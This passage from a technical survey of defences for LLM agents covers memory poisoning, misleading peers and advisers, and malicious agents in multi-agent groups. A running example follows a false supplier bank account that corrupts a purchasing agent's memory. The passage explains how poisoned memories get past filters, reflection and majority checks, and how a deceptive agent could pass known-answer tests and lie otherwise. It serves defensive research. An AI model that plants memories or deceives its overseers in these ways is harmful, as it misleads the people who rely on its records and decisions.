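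Code merging was the exception. Agents using the harness solved 83.3% of tasks with a helpful adviser and 63.3% with a misleading one, compared with 66.7% alone, so they kept much of the benefit of good advice at little risk. Their ratings of good recommendations averaged +0.917, which made a helpful adviser easy to recognise. In web navigation, the average was only +0.049, probably because nearly every site looked dangerous, and agents with the harness and a helpful adviser solved 66.7% of tasks, fewer than the 79.2% they solved alone.

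The choice of $\tau$ also matters. Robinson and colleagues attribute much of the lost benefit to the agents' high success rates alone, which set a high bar for advisers. But when they lowered $\tau$ to 0.2, agents with a misleading adviser solved just 1.4% of tasks. An agent that underestimates its own ability is therefore easy to mislead even with the harness. In the additional box-pushing puzzles, the plain warning worked better than the harness under misleading advice, because models rated harmful moves too favourably. The harness uses more tokens per action, but it produces a list of ratings that a person can inspect.

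This approach needs no outside feedback because it uses the model's own ratings instead of verdicts. However, the purchasing agent's model has no basis for rating a payment to one account number above a payment to another. A sensible rating would be zero, which leaves $\lambda$ unchanged.

### Teaching models to use a peer's history

Another approach is to show the model its peers' past answers and let it work out whom to trust. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found that small models mostly ignored such a history. They used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, to train two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics and coding questions. Each model saw five earlier rounds in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong, followed by a new question and both peers' answers.

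The researchers then swapped the two peers' behaviour in the final round only. A model that relied on the history should have adopted the formerly reliable peer's wrong answer. When the peers explained their reasoning, accuracy changed by at most about five points, so the models had been evaluating the new answers and making little use of the history. When both peers were wrong in the final round, accuracy fell below 50%, and below 15% if the peers gave answers without reasoning.

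Epistemic Context Learning separates the two judgements into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. In the second, it gets the new question, the peers' answers and the profiles it wrote, but not the history. During training, it also receives a reward for naming the reliable peer at the end of the first stage. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on the two-peer test.

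| Training | Maths, answers only | Maths, with reasoning | Coding, answers only | Coding, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Two stages | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two stages and the reward | 81.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

Separating the stages was essential. Training a one-stage model with the same reward lowered its accuracy on the maths questions from 73.0% to 62.2% when peers gave only answers. The model had learned to guess which peer was reliable from the current answers instead of using the history.

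Zhou and colleagues also ran a harder test with four peers. One always gave correct answers, and the other three gave wrong ones with small, deliberate errors in their reasoning. With answers only, and without any further training, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 90% to 100% on difficult science questions and GPT-5.2 rose from 92.5% to 97.5%. The test had 40 questions, so Gemini 3 Pro got four more right and GPT-5.2 got two more. The 100% score is less impressive than it looks, because the model only had to choose the peer that was always right. When the peers were ordinary models of different strengths, the method sometimes lowered accuracy, and Gemini 3 Pro got two fewer questions right.

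A model that uses the history is more vulnerable when a trusted peer becomes unreliable. In the swap test, Gemini 3 Flash with Epistemic Context Learning lost more than 40% of its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could exploit trust in a peer that later fails or comes under their control.

The history contains earlier questions and answers but doesn't record which answers were correct. The benchmark identifies the reliable peer during training, but afterwards the model has to judge the old answers from its own knowledge. This works for mathematics, but the model could learn almost nothing from a list of account numbers that a supplier has sent over the years unless someone had noted which were right.

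### Keeping separate records for different tasks

A supplier may be accurate about delivery dates but careless about invoices, so one overall score can mislead. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) presents a memory that records each peer's competence by type of task. A central model receives answers from several peers and uses this memory to decide whose answer to accept.

For each task $t$, the software computes a vector $\phi_t$ of length 1, so that similar tasks have vectors pointing in similar directions. After the decision it learns whether peer $p$ was right ($c_{p,t} = 1$) or wrong ($c_{p,t} = -1$). It updates a matrix for that peer,

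$$M_p \leftarrow \gamma M_p + \eta\, c_{p,t}\, \phi_t \phi_t^{\top},$$

where $\gamma$ is a forgetting factor below 1 and $\eta$ sets the weight of new evidence. For a new task with vector $\phi$, the peer's score is $\phi^{\top} M_p\, \phi$. Written out, this is a discounted sum over past tasks,

$$\text{score}_p(\phi) = \eta \sum_{j} \gamma^{\,a_j}\, c_{p,j}\,(\phi \cdot \phi_j)^2,$$

where $a_j$ is the number of updates since task $j$. If all tasks were identical, the score would be a running count of right answers minus wrong ones, with old outcomes fading as in the beta example. When two tasks have nothing in common, $\phi \cdot \phi_j$ is zero and the old outcome has no effect. Ten years of accurate delivery dates would then add little to a supplier's score on bank details.

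The researchers used three peers, with strengths in mathematics, answering questions from documents, and code. They varied how much of the history favoured a different peer from the usual one. The memory helped when the history was consistent. With Qwen3.5-9B as the central model, it raised accuracy from 66.5% to 71.8% when the usual pattern held throughout, and from 71.0% to 77.0% when 90% of the history favoured a different peer. When the history was split evenly, the memory lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 66.0%, and three of the other four central models also did worse.

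Feng and colleagues interpret this as the memory accurately reflecting ambiguous evidence. But a sender who tells the truth half the time is a realistic opponent, and with such senders the central model would usually have done better without memory.

On six sets of questions from outside the training subjects, a vote weighted by these records was right about 61% of the time, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary majority vote and 57.5% for always choosing the best single peer. This gain is small. It didn't require retraining the peers, but the software needed the correct answer after every decision. The researchers also tried withholding up to 95% of these verdicts, and accuracy improved as verdicts became more frequent. A task without a verdict adds nothing to the record, while the forgetting factor still shrinks what is already there.

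### When peers make the same mistakes

Individual records say nothing about whether peers fail together. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and three peers who are each right 70% of the time all call it true. If their errors are independent, the chance that the claim is true is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 0.93.$$

If the three are effectively copies of one peer, the chance is only 70%. If they act as copies on 30% of claims and independently on the rest, their agreement gives about 81%. In the earlier examples of this problem, several agents had repeated one report. The problem can also arise without repetition, because models with similar training can make the same mistake separately.

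Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly, using two large collections of benchmark results. In one collection, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and in the other 97.5% of pairs did. More accurate models had more errors in common. Models from the same company agreed on errors somewhat more often, but using models from several companies may not reduce shared errors much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models used as judges were about as correlated across providers as within one provider.

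In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer for 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted a correct minority.

Σ-Mem therefore keeps a second matrix for relations between peers. After each task, the software subtracts the group's average result from each peer's result and multiplies the differences for every pair of peers. If two peers fail while another succeeds, the entry linking the two that failed rises, and their entries with the successful peer fall. The central model can then consider these shared failures when those two peers agree. Adding this matrix changed accuracy by −0.3 to +3.1 points in the tests with shifting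 histories, and it helped in 18 of 20 comparisons.

If all the peers are wrong, however, each one equals the group average, every difference is zero, and the software records no new relation. The matrix can therefore reveal a clique within a group but not a mistake that the whole group shares, which is when agreement is most misleading.

### Scoring the members of a group

Trust records can also limit the influence of saboteurs when several agents work on one answer. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score that starts at a default value such as 0.5. After each question, a judge grades the group's final answer with a reward $r_t$ from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The new score is

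$$C_{i,t} = C_{i,t-1}\,(1 + \eta\, k_i\, r_t),$$

where $C_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s credibility, $k_i$ its contribution and $\eta$ the learning rate. An agent that talks the group into a wrong answer has a high contribution and a negative reward, so it loses the most. An honest agent whom the others ignored loses little. Because the rule multiplies the old score, an agent with very low credibility also recovers slowly, however good its later answers are.

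The main tests used five small models, three of them instructed to mislead. A coordinator given the scores usually produced better answers than one without them. With Qwen2.5-7B agents on arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 65% to 75.5% in one layout, but it fell by seven points in one of the other comparisons. A plain majority vote did even better on the arithmetic problems, even though most of the group was dishonest. Some of the misleading agents had switched to the right answer during the discussion, either because honest agents had persuaded them or to avoid suspicion.

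The credibility scores depend on the judge, which was GPT-4o mini. When the researchers replaced it with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on those arithmetic problems dropped by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini could not grade code reliably. A single agent solved 32% of the coding tasks before the group talked, while the group with credibility scores solved at most 16%. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that an organisation with a judge capable of grading the answers might do better to give that judge the task.

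In *SentinelNet*, Feng and Pan (2025) use a small judge, trained in advance, instead of calling a large one. They generated more than 100,000 pairs of good and bad contributions from debates whose correct answers they knew, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to score the good ones higher. Each protected agent uses this model to rank its peers' messages in every round, and ignores the lowest-ranked senders from then on.

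When three of the eight agents were malicious, SentinelNet classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the questions. It wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of malicious ones. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes detection as close to 100% within two rounds. Against the strongest attacks, the groups reached 83% to 88% accuracy by the third round, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack. Scoring added only about 5% to the time per round.

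The elimination rule suits the test better than a supplier channel. It removes a fixed number of senders in the first round, even if all of them are honest, and never readmits them. A supplier could permanently lose its standing with the agent over one clumsy message. A trust record with forgetting would at least let the supplier recover.

### Suspicion without proof

In the party game Werewolf, players must judge each other with very little proof. For *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 eight-player games. Two players are Werewolves, who secretly remove someone each night. The others are four Villagers, a Seer who can learn one player's role each night, and a Doctor who can protect one player. By day, everyone debates and votes on whom to expel.

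After each statement, the other players rate how suspicious it seems, from 0 to 1. Each observer's suspicion $D$ of a speaker then becomes

$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,s + 0.3\,D_{\text{old}},$$

where $s$ is the rating of the latest statement. This is rapid forgetting. Two statements later, the original rating has only 9% of its initial weight.

Over the rounds, average suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% to 62%, while suspicion of Villagers and the Doctor stayed at 44% to 46%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that longer interaction helps players identify liars. But Werewolves won 70 games and Villagers only ten. Suspicion scores also barely separated deceptive statements from honest ones, reaching 0.55 to 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

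The paper's figures are hard to reconcile. In a table of averages, suspicion of the Doctor is 60.8%, higher than the 53.3% for Werewolves. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of Werewolf turns, but the detailed results cover 324 statements, and in them Werewolves label 56 of their own 74 statements deceptive. The rise in suspicion is therefore tentative evidence at best.

The labels are also unusual because the speakers themselves reported whether each statement was deceptive. Villagers called 71% of their own statements deceptive, almost as often as Werewolves did, since many counted caution or silence about something as deception. Players couldn't see these labels during the game. They could only react to how a statement sounded and what they had deduced, so honest players with something to hide drew suspicion. For example, suspicion of the Seer averaged 57.2% before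 the Seer revealed what it had learned and 48.5% afterwards.

### Who decides what was true

All these methods turn past exchanges into a judgement about the sender, but they get their verdicts in very different ways.

| Method | Source of the verdicts | If the source cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance harness | The agent's own ratings of recommended actions | The adviser's score stays the same |
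| Epistemic Context Learning | Known answers in training, the model's own judgement in use | The peer profiles become guesses |
| Σ-Mem | The correct answer after each decision | The record fades |
| Credibility scoring | A judge model | Bad grades can reward saboteurs |
| SentinelNet | Known answers in training, a small scoring model in use | The lowest-ranked senders are still blocked |
| SuperLocalMemory | Signals from the memory software | A false but consistent entry can raise trust |
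| WOLF | Other players' impressions | Cautious honest players look guilty |

An owner can create reliable verdicts by asking questions with known answers. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the owner of a group of agents asks such questions before the agents can influence each other, and uses the results to set how much weight each agent's messages get. In one version, ten warm-up questions fix the weights for the rest of the run. In another, the owner updates the weights on a random 20% of later questions. Fixed weights can't adjust if an agent starts lying after the warm-up. Occasional tests work only if a dishonest agent can't recognise them. Otherwise, it can answer the tests correctly and lie the rest of the time.

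For a supplier's bank details, a test question could ask for an account number that the company has already confirmed, but an intruder in the supplier's mailbox would know that number too. There are also likely to be few past claims of this type to learn from, since a supplier may change banks only once in ten years.

The false notice is exposed when the genuine supplier asks why its invoice is unpaid. Until then, software that counts a lack of complaints as success may even raise the sender's trust score. After the complaint, the software has to decide whose score to lower. If an impostor posted the notice, lowering the supplier's score would make the agent less likely to believe the supplier's correction.

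## Using reflection to re-examine stored messages

By the time the supplier asks why its invoice is unpaid, the false account number has been in the purchasing agent's memory for weeks. The agent may also hold a record of the payment it made and a note that the new account works. Changing someone's trust score leaves these records in place. To correct them, the agent needs reflection, a step in which the model reviews past messages, memories or results and writes a judgement that changes what it keeps or trusts.

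In a reflection step, the software shows the model some stored items $S$, any evidence $E$ that has arrived since the agent stored them, and a question $q$. The model returns a verdict $v$ and a note $n$ with its reasons:

$$(v, n) = \mathrm{Reflect}(S, E, q).$$

After the complaint, $S$ would include the channel post, the note about the supplier and the payment record. $E$ would be the complaint, and $q$ might be whether anything besides the post supports the new number. If nothing does, the verdict should be to quarantine the number. The software, rather than the model, then has to move the record, because a model may still act on a message it has just rated as doubtful, as Kanaan and colleagues found with incoming notices.

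| Move | Good grounds for it |
|---|---|
| From trusted memory to quarantine | The supplier disputes the number, or its only source turns out to be the post |
| From quarantine to trusted memory | The bank or a known contact at the supplier confirms the number |
| From quarantine to deletion | A check shows that the number is false, and the agent has found the other records that depend on it |

The agent should delete the post last, because afterward it can no longer tell that its note about the supplier came from that post.

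An agent can reflect on a schedule, whenever it retrieves a memory, when a new message contradicts an old one, or after a failure. Waiting for a visibly wrong answer is risky. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* that monitoring an agent's answers often fails to reveal that it is relying on a memory that is no longer valid.

### Two early designs

Researchers first used reflection to make agents more capable, with no attacker in mind. Du describes two influential designs from 2023. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, an agent that fails a task writes an explanation of what went wrong, and the software adds it to the model's context for the next attempt, without retraining the model. Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection.

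Generative Agents, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, simulated a town of 25 characters who each kept a dated record of observations. From time to time, the model grouped related observations and wrote a broader conclusion, for example that a neighbour who kept eating alone seemed withdrawn. When the researchers removed this step, the characters' behaviour became repetitive within 48 simulated hours.

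Both designs put the model's own conclusions into memory, where a wrong conclusion can affect later decisions just as a false message can.

### A scheduled review

AgentSafe, which screens incoming messages against written criteria, also reviews its memory periodically. Mao and colleagues define the review of agent $v_j$'s memory at time $t$ as

$$R(v_j,t) = l(\rho^t), \qquad \rho^t = \{\text{reflection}, \mathcal{C}, M^t_{\text{junk}}\},$$

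where $l$ is a language model, $\mathcal{C}$ is the library of criteria and $M^t_{\text{junk}}$ is the junk memory. If $F_\ell$ is the set of messages that the model marks as junk, the software removes them from the trusted memory at security level $\ell$:

$$M_\ell \leftarrow M_\ell \setminus F_\ell.$$

The paper is unclear about what the model reads. The prompt $\rho^t$ contains the criteria and the junk memory but none of the trusted messages that the model is supposed to judge. The paper's cost estimate multiplies the size of each memory layer by the size of the junk memory, which suggests that the model compares trusted messages with known junk. An appendix gives a different procedure, in which the software repeats the original similarity test on every trusted message. That test would give the same results and remove nothing unless the criteria or the threshold had changed since the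 messages arrived.

The review seems to help. Over 30 turns of attacks on memory, AgentSafe stopped 88% to 95% of attacks with the review and 82% to 88% without it. The difference was largest at turn 10, when the rates were 95% and 83%. Mao and colleagues don't say which memory attack they used. It was probably the type that floods the agent with false or irrelevant messages, because attacks of the other type, which impersonate a trusted agent, got through much more often in their main experiment than attacks did in this test.

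In a separate test of AgentSafe's parts, the layered memory alone, with its criteria, junk memory and review, stopped 75% to 86% of memory attacks. The permission and identity checks alone stopped 38% to 52%.

Neither test measured how many legitimate messages the review removed, and the paper describes no way for a message to leave junk memory. A supplier's genuine notice of a new bank account could therefore stay there permanently. If the model does compare trusted messages with junk, the supplier's next message about that account would also look like junk.

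### Comparing memories with each other

A false record may look harmless until the agent faces a particular task. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks memories at retrieval, when the agent already has a task, by examining what each memory would lead the agent to do.

Suppose an invoice arrives and the software retrieves several records about the supplier. For each record $m_i$, the model works out a response to the task $x$ using that record. It then condenses its reasoning into a short chain of entities and relations, $\hat{\rho}_i = \Lambda(x, m_i)$. One chain might link the supplier to the invoice and the invoice to a particular account. The software keeps the memories whose chains are close enough to the others,

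$$M_{\text{val}} = \{\, m_i : \mathcal{S}_{\text{div}}(\hat{\rho}_i, \hat{P}) \le \tau \,\},$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the set of all the chains, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{div}}$ measures how far one chain diverges from the rest and $\tau$ is a threshold. In the main version, a language model replaces the numerical score. It writes a plan that represents the consensus and marks each chain as consistent with that plan or not.

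The agent then makes its own plan from the memories that remain. Each rejected chain goes into a separate store as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, the software searches this store for reasoning similar to the agent's plan. If it finds any, it warns the model about the earlier mistake and makes it reconsider the plan.

Wei and colleagues tested the system on an agent that answers questions from hospital records and another that answers general questions. The table shows how often a planted memory changed the final result, for two models and two retrieval methods.

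| Model and retrieval method | Hospital, no defence | Hospital, A-MemGuard | General, no defence | General, A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 36.0% | 23.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 48.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% | 12.8% | 28.2% | 18.0% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% | 6.4% | 53.8% | 34.4% |

The abstract of *A-MemGuard*, including the ICML 2026 conference version, reports that the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. That matches the hospital results at the retrieval stage, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Success in changing the final result fell less, by between 64% and 94% on hospital questions and between 11% and 36% on general ones.

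The researchers also tested an attack in which the attacker can only talk to the agent and relies on it to store the false reasoning. A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini and from 63.3% to 23.3% with Llama. Without an attack, A-MemGuard's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.7 points to a gain of 14.1.

To see which parts mattered, Wei and colleagues removed them one at a time from the Llama agent for hospital records.

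| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| Judge checks only consistency, not safety | 38.3% | 58.3% |
| No lessons | 40.6% | 38.3% |
| No comparison and no lessons | 71.3% | 44.7% |

Comparing the memories provided most of the protection. The lessons reduced attack success by only about four points, but removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 25 points. Strangely, removing only the lessons lowered accuracy more than removing both the lessons and the comparison, and the paper doesn't explain why.

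Retrieving more memories also lowered the attack success rate, from 42.1% with two memories to 4.3% with eight. Most of the percentages for this agent are multiples of 1/47, so the 4.3% is probably two cases out of 47. When the researchers replaced the judge with a measure of distance between texts, at least 72% of attacks succeeded at every threshold they tried.

### Three copies of one lie

A-MemGuard depends on most of the retrieved memories being sound. Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the whole store is malicious, but most of the few records that match an invoice could still be malicious.

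Suppose the purchasing agent retrieves five records. The accountant's original entry and a payment from last year both contain the supplier's real account. The agent's note from the channel, the shared supplier list and last month's payment all contain the false one. Three of the five chains lead to the false account, so the judge treats that as the consensus and rejects the two sound records. The reasoning that led to the real account then becomes a lesson, so when the supplier complains and the agent plans to pay the real account, the software warns it that this was a mistake.

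If a fraction $f$ of the matching records is false and the software draws $K$ of them independently, with $K$ odd, the chance of a false majority is

$$\sum_{i=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{i} f^{\,i} (1-f)^{K-i}.$$

With $f = 0.2$, this chance is 5.8% for five records and 2.0% for nine. With $f = 0.6$, it rises from 68% to 73%. Retrieving more memories therefore helps only when most of the matching ones are sound, as they apparently were in the hospital test. Memories are also not retrieved independently, because copies of one claim have similar wording and are likely to come up together.

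Provenance could help by letting the software count sources instead of records. The three false records all come from one post. The two accurate ones may both come from the accountant's entry, in which case each side has one source. The agent can't tell from this count which source is right, but it can tell that it needs to check.

A majority can also preserve outdated facts. After a genuine change of bank, only the newest record has the right account, and it conflicts with several years of payments. A-MemGuard would tend to reject the new record and store the correct reasoning as a mistake. In a published example with four memories, the judge rejects the attacker's memory but also a sound one that is merely less relevant to the question. Under the system's rule, the reasoning from that sound memory would also become a lesson.

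Wei and colleagues argue that malicious memories stand out because their chains share less than 1% of their relations with sound ones. But they don't report how many relations two groups of sound records share, which could also be low if the records concern different subjects.

### When a new message contradicts a stored belief

Reflection can also start when a new message contradicts the agent's memory. Du recommends several rules for such conflicts, including preferring the newest record and ranking a user's statements above the agent's inferences. Preferring the newest record usually gives the right address for a customer who has moved, but applying the same rule to a supplier's bank account would let anyone redirect payments by sending new account details.

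Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, tests a rule that takes account of how confident the agent is. Let $\hat{\kappa}(b)$ be the agent's confidence in a stored belief $b$, from 0 to 1. The agent accepts a correction if

$$\hat{\kappa}(b) < 0.75 \quad \text{or a separate document store supports the correction.}$$

The agent stores an accepted correction with a confidence of 0.85. If it rejects a correction, it keeps the old belief and logs the refusal. The table shows the rule applied to the supplier's account.

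| Stored account | Confidence | New message | Support in the document store | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.90 | A false new number | None | The agent keeps the real account |
| Real, but about to close | 0.90 | A genuine new number | None yet | The agent keeps the old account |
| Real | 0.60 | A false new number | None | The agent accepts the false number and stores it at 0.85 |
| False | 0.85 | The supplier's protest | None | The agent keeps the false number |
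| False | 0.85 | The supplier's protest | Confirmation from the bank | The agent restores the real account |

A strong belief protects the agent from the lie but also makes it slower to accept a genuine change. If the belief is weak, a single unsupported message can replace it, and the new belief is then strong enough to resist a true correction. The document store can't prevent this, because the rule accepts a correction to a weak belief even when the store contradicts the correction. Cochinescu acknowledges that a malicious user could rewrite any weakly held belief.

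A purchasing agent could avoid the problem by requiring independent support for every change of payment details, even when it has little confidence in the old ones. Otherwise, a false number already in the document store could replace even the agent's strongest belief. The agent could also store an accepted correction with no more confidence than its source deserves.

Cochinescu tested the rule with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 60 facts about capitals and continents. When a correction contradicted a belief the agent held, the agent accepted 44% of true corrections (12 of 27) and 15% of false ones (19 of 131). The paper's main figures, 87.5% of true corrections accepted and 42.0% of false ones, are higher because they include facts on which the agent had no stored belief, where the rule accepts every correction without a check. The difference in acceptance between true and false corrections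 came largely from the document store, which covered 34 of the 60 subjects and had only one outdated entry.

The rule also depends on the confidence estimate, which Cochinescu took as the lower of two numbers: the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, and the share of eight further attempts that agreed with that answer. In one case, the average probability was 0.94 for a city that was no longer the capital. Neither number helps determine whether a supplier's account is genuine.

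### Reflections that repeat a mistake

Reflection can create false beliefs even when every message the agent received was true. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined this in *Honest Lying*, using old logs of Reflexion agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agents did simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. They had up to 15 attempts at each task, and after a failed attempt they were told only that it had failed.

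The researchers measured how often an agent repeated itself:

$$\text{repetition rate} = \frac{\text{later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one}}{\text{all reflections after the first}}.$$

Sixteen of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection had a rate of 0.5 or more. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine but wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, although the environment repeated the correct instructions before every attempt.

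Tasks with repetitive reflections took more attempts, but they may have been harder. Dixit and colleagues therefore reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. On its first attempt, the agent solved two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, even without the false reflections. The direct evidence that memory caused the delay comes from only two tasks.

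The remedy was to give the model evidence from the failed attempt. A simple program listed the actions that had no effect and those the agent kept repeating, and the model then had to explain these failures. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. Part of the improvement in naming the object was almost automatic, because the new prompt also restated the task. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, only one more than with no memory.

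A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without this help, but it also solved only two tasks. Accurate reflections were not enough when the model lacked the ability to do the task. Current models are far stronger than either, so they would probably not keep mistaking a mug for a tomato.

### Lessons from bad luck

Current models can make a subtler mistake when a good decision fails by chance. An agent that writes a lesson from the failure may then abandon the decision. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with eleven recent models in 256 invented situations.

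In each situation, an agent regularly did a task with one of two tools. A log of at least 180 past runs of each tool showed that the better one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. The model received a scripted account of one run, in which the chosen tool either worked or failed because of a temporary error. It then wrote a lesson from that account, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published method for turning an agent's experience into memories. A fresh session of the same model received the full log, the last result and one memory, and chose a tool for the next run.

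After a chance failure of the better tool, models given a lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models given an irrelevant memory. The rate was also 0.4% with a lesson written from a success. The lesson contained no new facts about the tools, since the model could already see the log and the last result.

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome. The second used the same instruction for successes and failures and allowed the model to conclude that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

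| Model | Ordinary lesson | Lesson with the added note | Lesson from the single instruction | Irrelevant memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
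| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The other five models were much less affected. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the main comparison. Lucky successes of the worse tool also had almost no effect, with the models then choosing it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant memory.

Some switches to the worse tool may have been justified. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in the half of the situations where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where a model could reasonably suspect that the better tool had developed a fault. Nakayashiki tested the remedies only with failures that did not indicate a real fault, so the remedies might also stop an agent from learning that a tool has broken.

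Models that resisted outsiders' instructions could still be misled by their own lessons. When the memory was a bare order to use the worse tool, Kimi K3 never obeyed in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed four times, but both were among the six models misled by their own lessons.

The purchasing agent could make this mistake if a brief fault at the bank caused a payment to the supplier's real account to fail. If the agent drew the lesson that the account is unreliable, it would be more likely to believe a later false notice that the supplier had a new account.

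### Evidence from outside the notes

A model that only rereads its notes gains no new information about the world. Let $c$ be a claim, $S$ the stored records and $n$ a reflection that the model writes from $S$ alone. The reflection depends only on those records and on chance in how the model generates text, so an ideal reasoner would conclude

$$P(c \mid S, n) = P(c \mid S).$$

A confident reflection that the new account is genuine should therefore leave the probability unchanged. If the agent stores the reflection and later counts it as another record supporting that account, it makes the same mistake as counting a reprinted news report twice.

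Rereading can still help, because language models are not ideal reasoners. A second look can reveal a contradiction the model missed or a conclusion that doesn't follow. But rereading won't expose a false record that is consistent with everything else in memory.

Requiring each reflection to cite the original records can correct some of the errors introduced by earlier rewriting. If the agent kept the channel post, it can see that its plain statement about the new account came from one unconfirmed message, and that the shared supplier list repeats the same message. It can also restore a "probably" that a summary dropped or remove a date that the memory software added. In Du's example, a reflection that a software service is unreliable would have to cite three specific failures. These citations also let people inspect the evidence.

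A reflection can cite a stored message accurately and still be wrong, because the message itself may be false. The channel post does contain the new account number, so a reflection that cites the post would still have the wrong account. Du notes that the cited cases may also be unrepresentative. Three real failures could all have happened on the same afternoon, and a list of failures leaves out the times when the service worked.

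Errors persist longest when they stop the agent from collecting evidence against them. Du describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain request always fails, never makes the request again and so never finds out that it works. Similarly, if the purchasing agent decides that the supplier's protests are fraudulent and stops reading them, its memory will contain nothing to contradict that decision. An expiry date on such conclusions would force the agent to test them again.

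For the bank account, that test could be a call to the phone number already on file. If the supplier says it never changed banks, the agent has evidence it could not have found in its own notes. It can then correct the supplier list, warn the bookkeeping agent and delete any lesson against paying the real account.

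## What filtering costs and how well it holds up in tests

A company can call a supplier to confirm a new account number because suppliers rarely change banks. Nobody can check every message in a busy channel this way, so the agent needs a filter to choose which ones to check. Researchers usually judge filters by the attacks they stop and overlook what happens to legitimate messages.

### Measuring a defence

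The success rate of a memory attack depends on whether the test ends at storage, retrieval or use. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a safety reminder that appears before and after the user's request. With the reminder, agents saved fewer malicious rules from outside files. But once a rule was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference to the harm the rule caused in a later session. Even a test that runs for a few sessions may be too short, since planted memories in *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) could still work after 100 or more harmless sessions.

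A defence should also be tested with no attacker present, to measure its false alarm rate and its score on ordinary tasks. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) includes an untrained version of a defence that stopped every attack in one test by rejecting nearly everything, but scored zero on ordinary tasks. A defence with a high false alarm rate can still score well on ordinary tasks, because dropping a sound message does no damage if the agent never needs it. Filtering also uses extra tokens and adds delay. The user has to wait for a check at retrieval, while a check on arrival can run in the background.

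The ordinary tasks should include genuine changes. As Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, point out, an agent that never alters a stored fact will do very well in a test that contains attacks but no real updates. Their own measure gives credit for an answer only if

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[C \subseteq S] = 1,$$

where $S$ is the set of records selected for the task and $C$ is the set of records the answer needs, all up to date and free of attacks. If memory doesn't hold those records, the score is zero. The researchers average the scores separately for ordinary inputs, changed facts and attacks. One system counts as more robust than another only if it is at least as good in all three categories and better in one.

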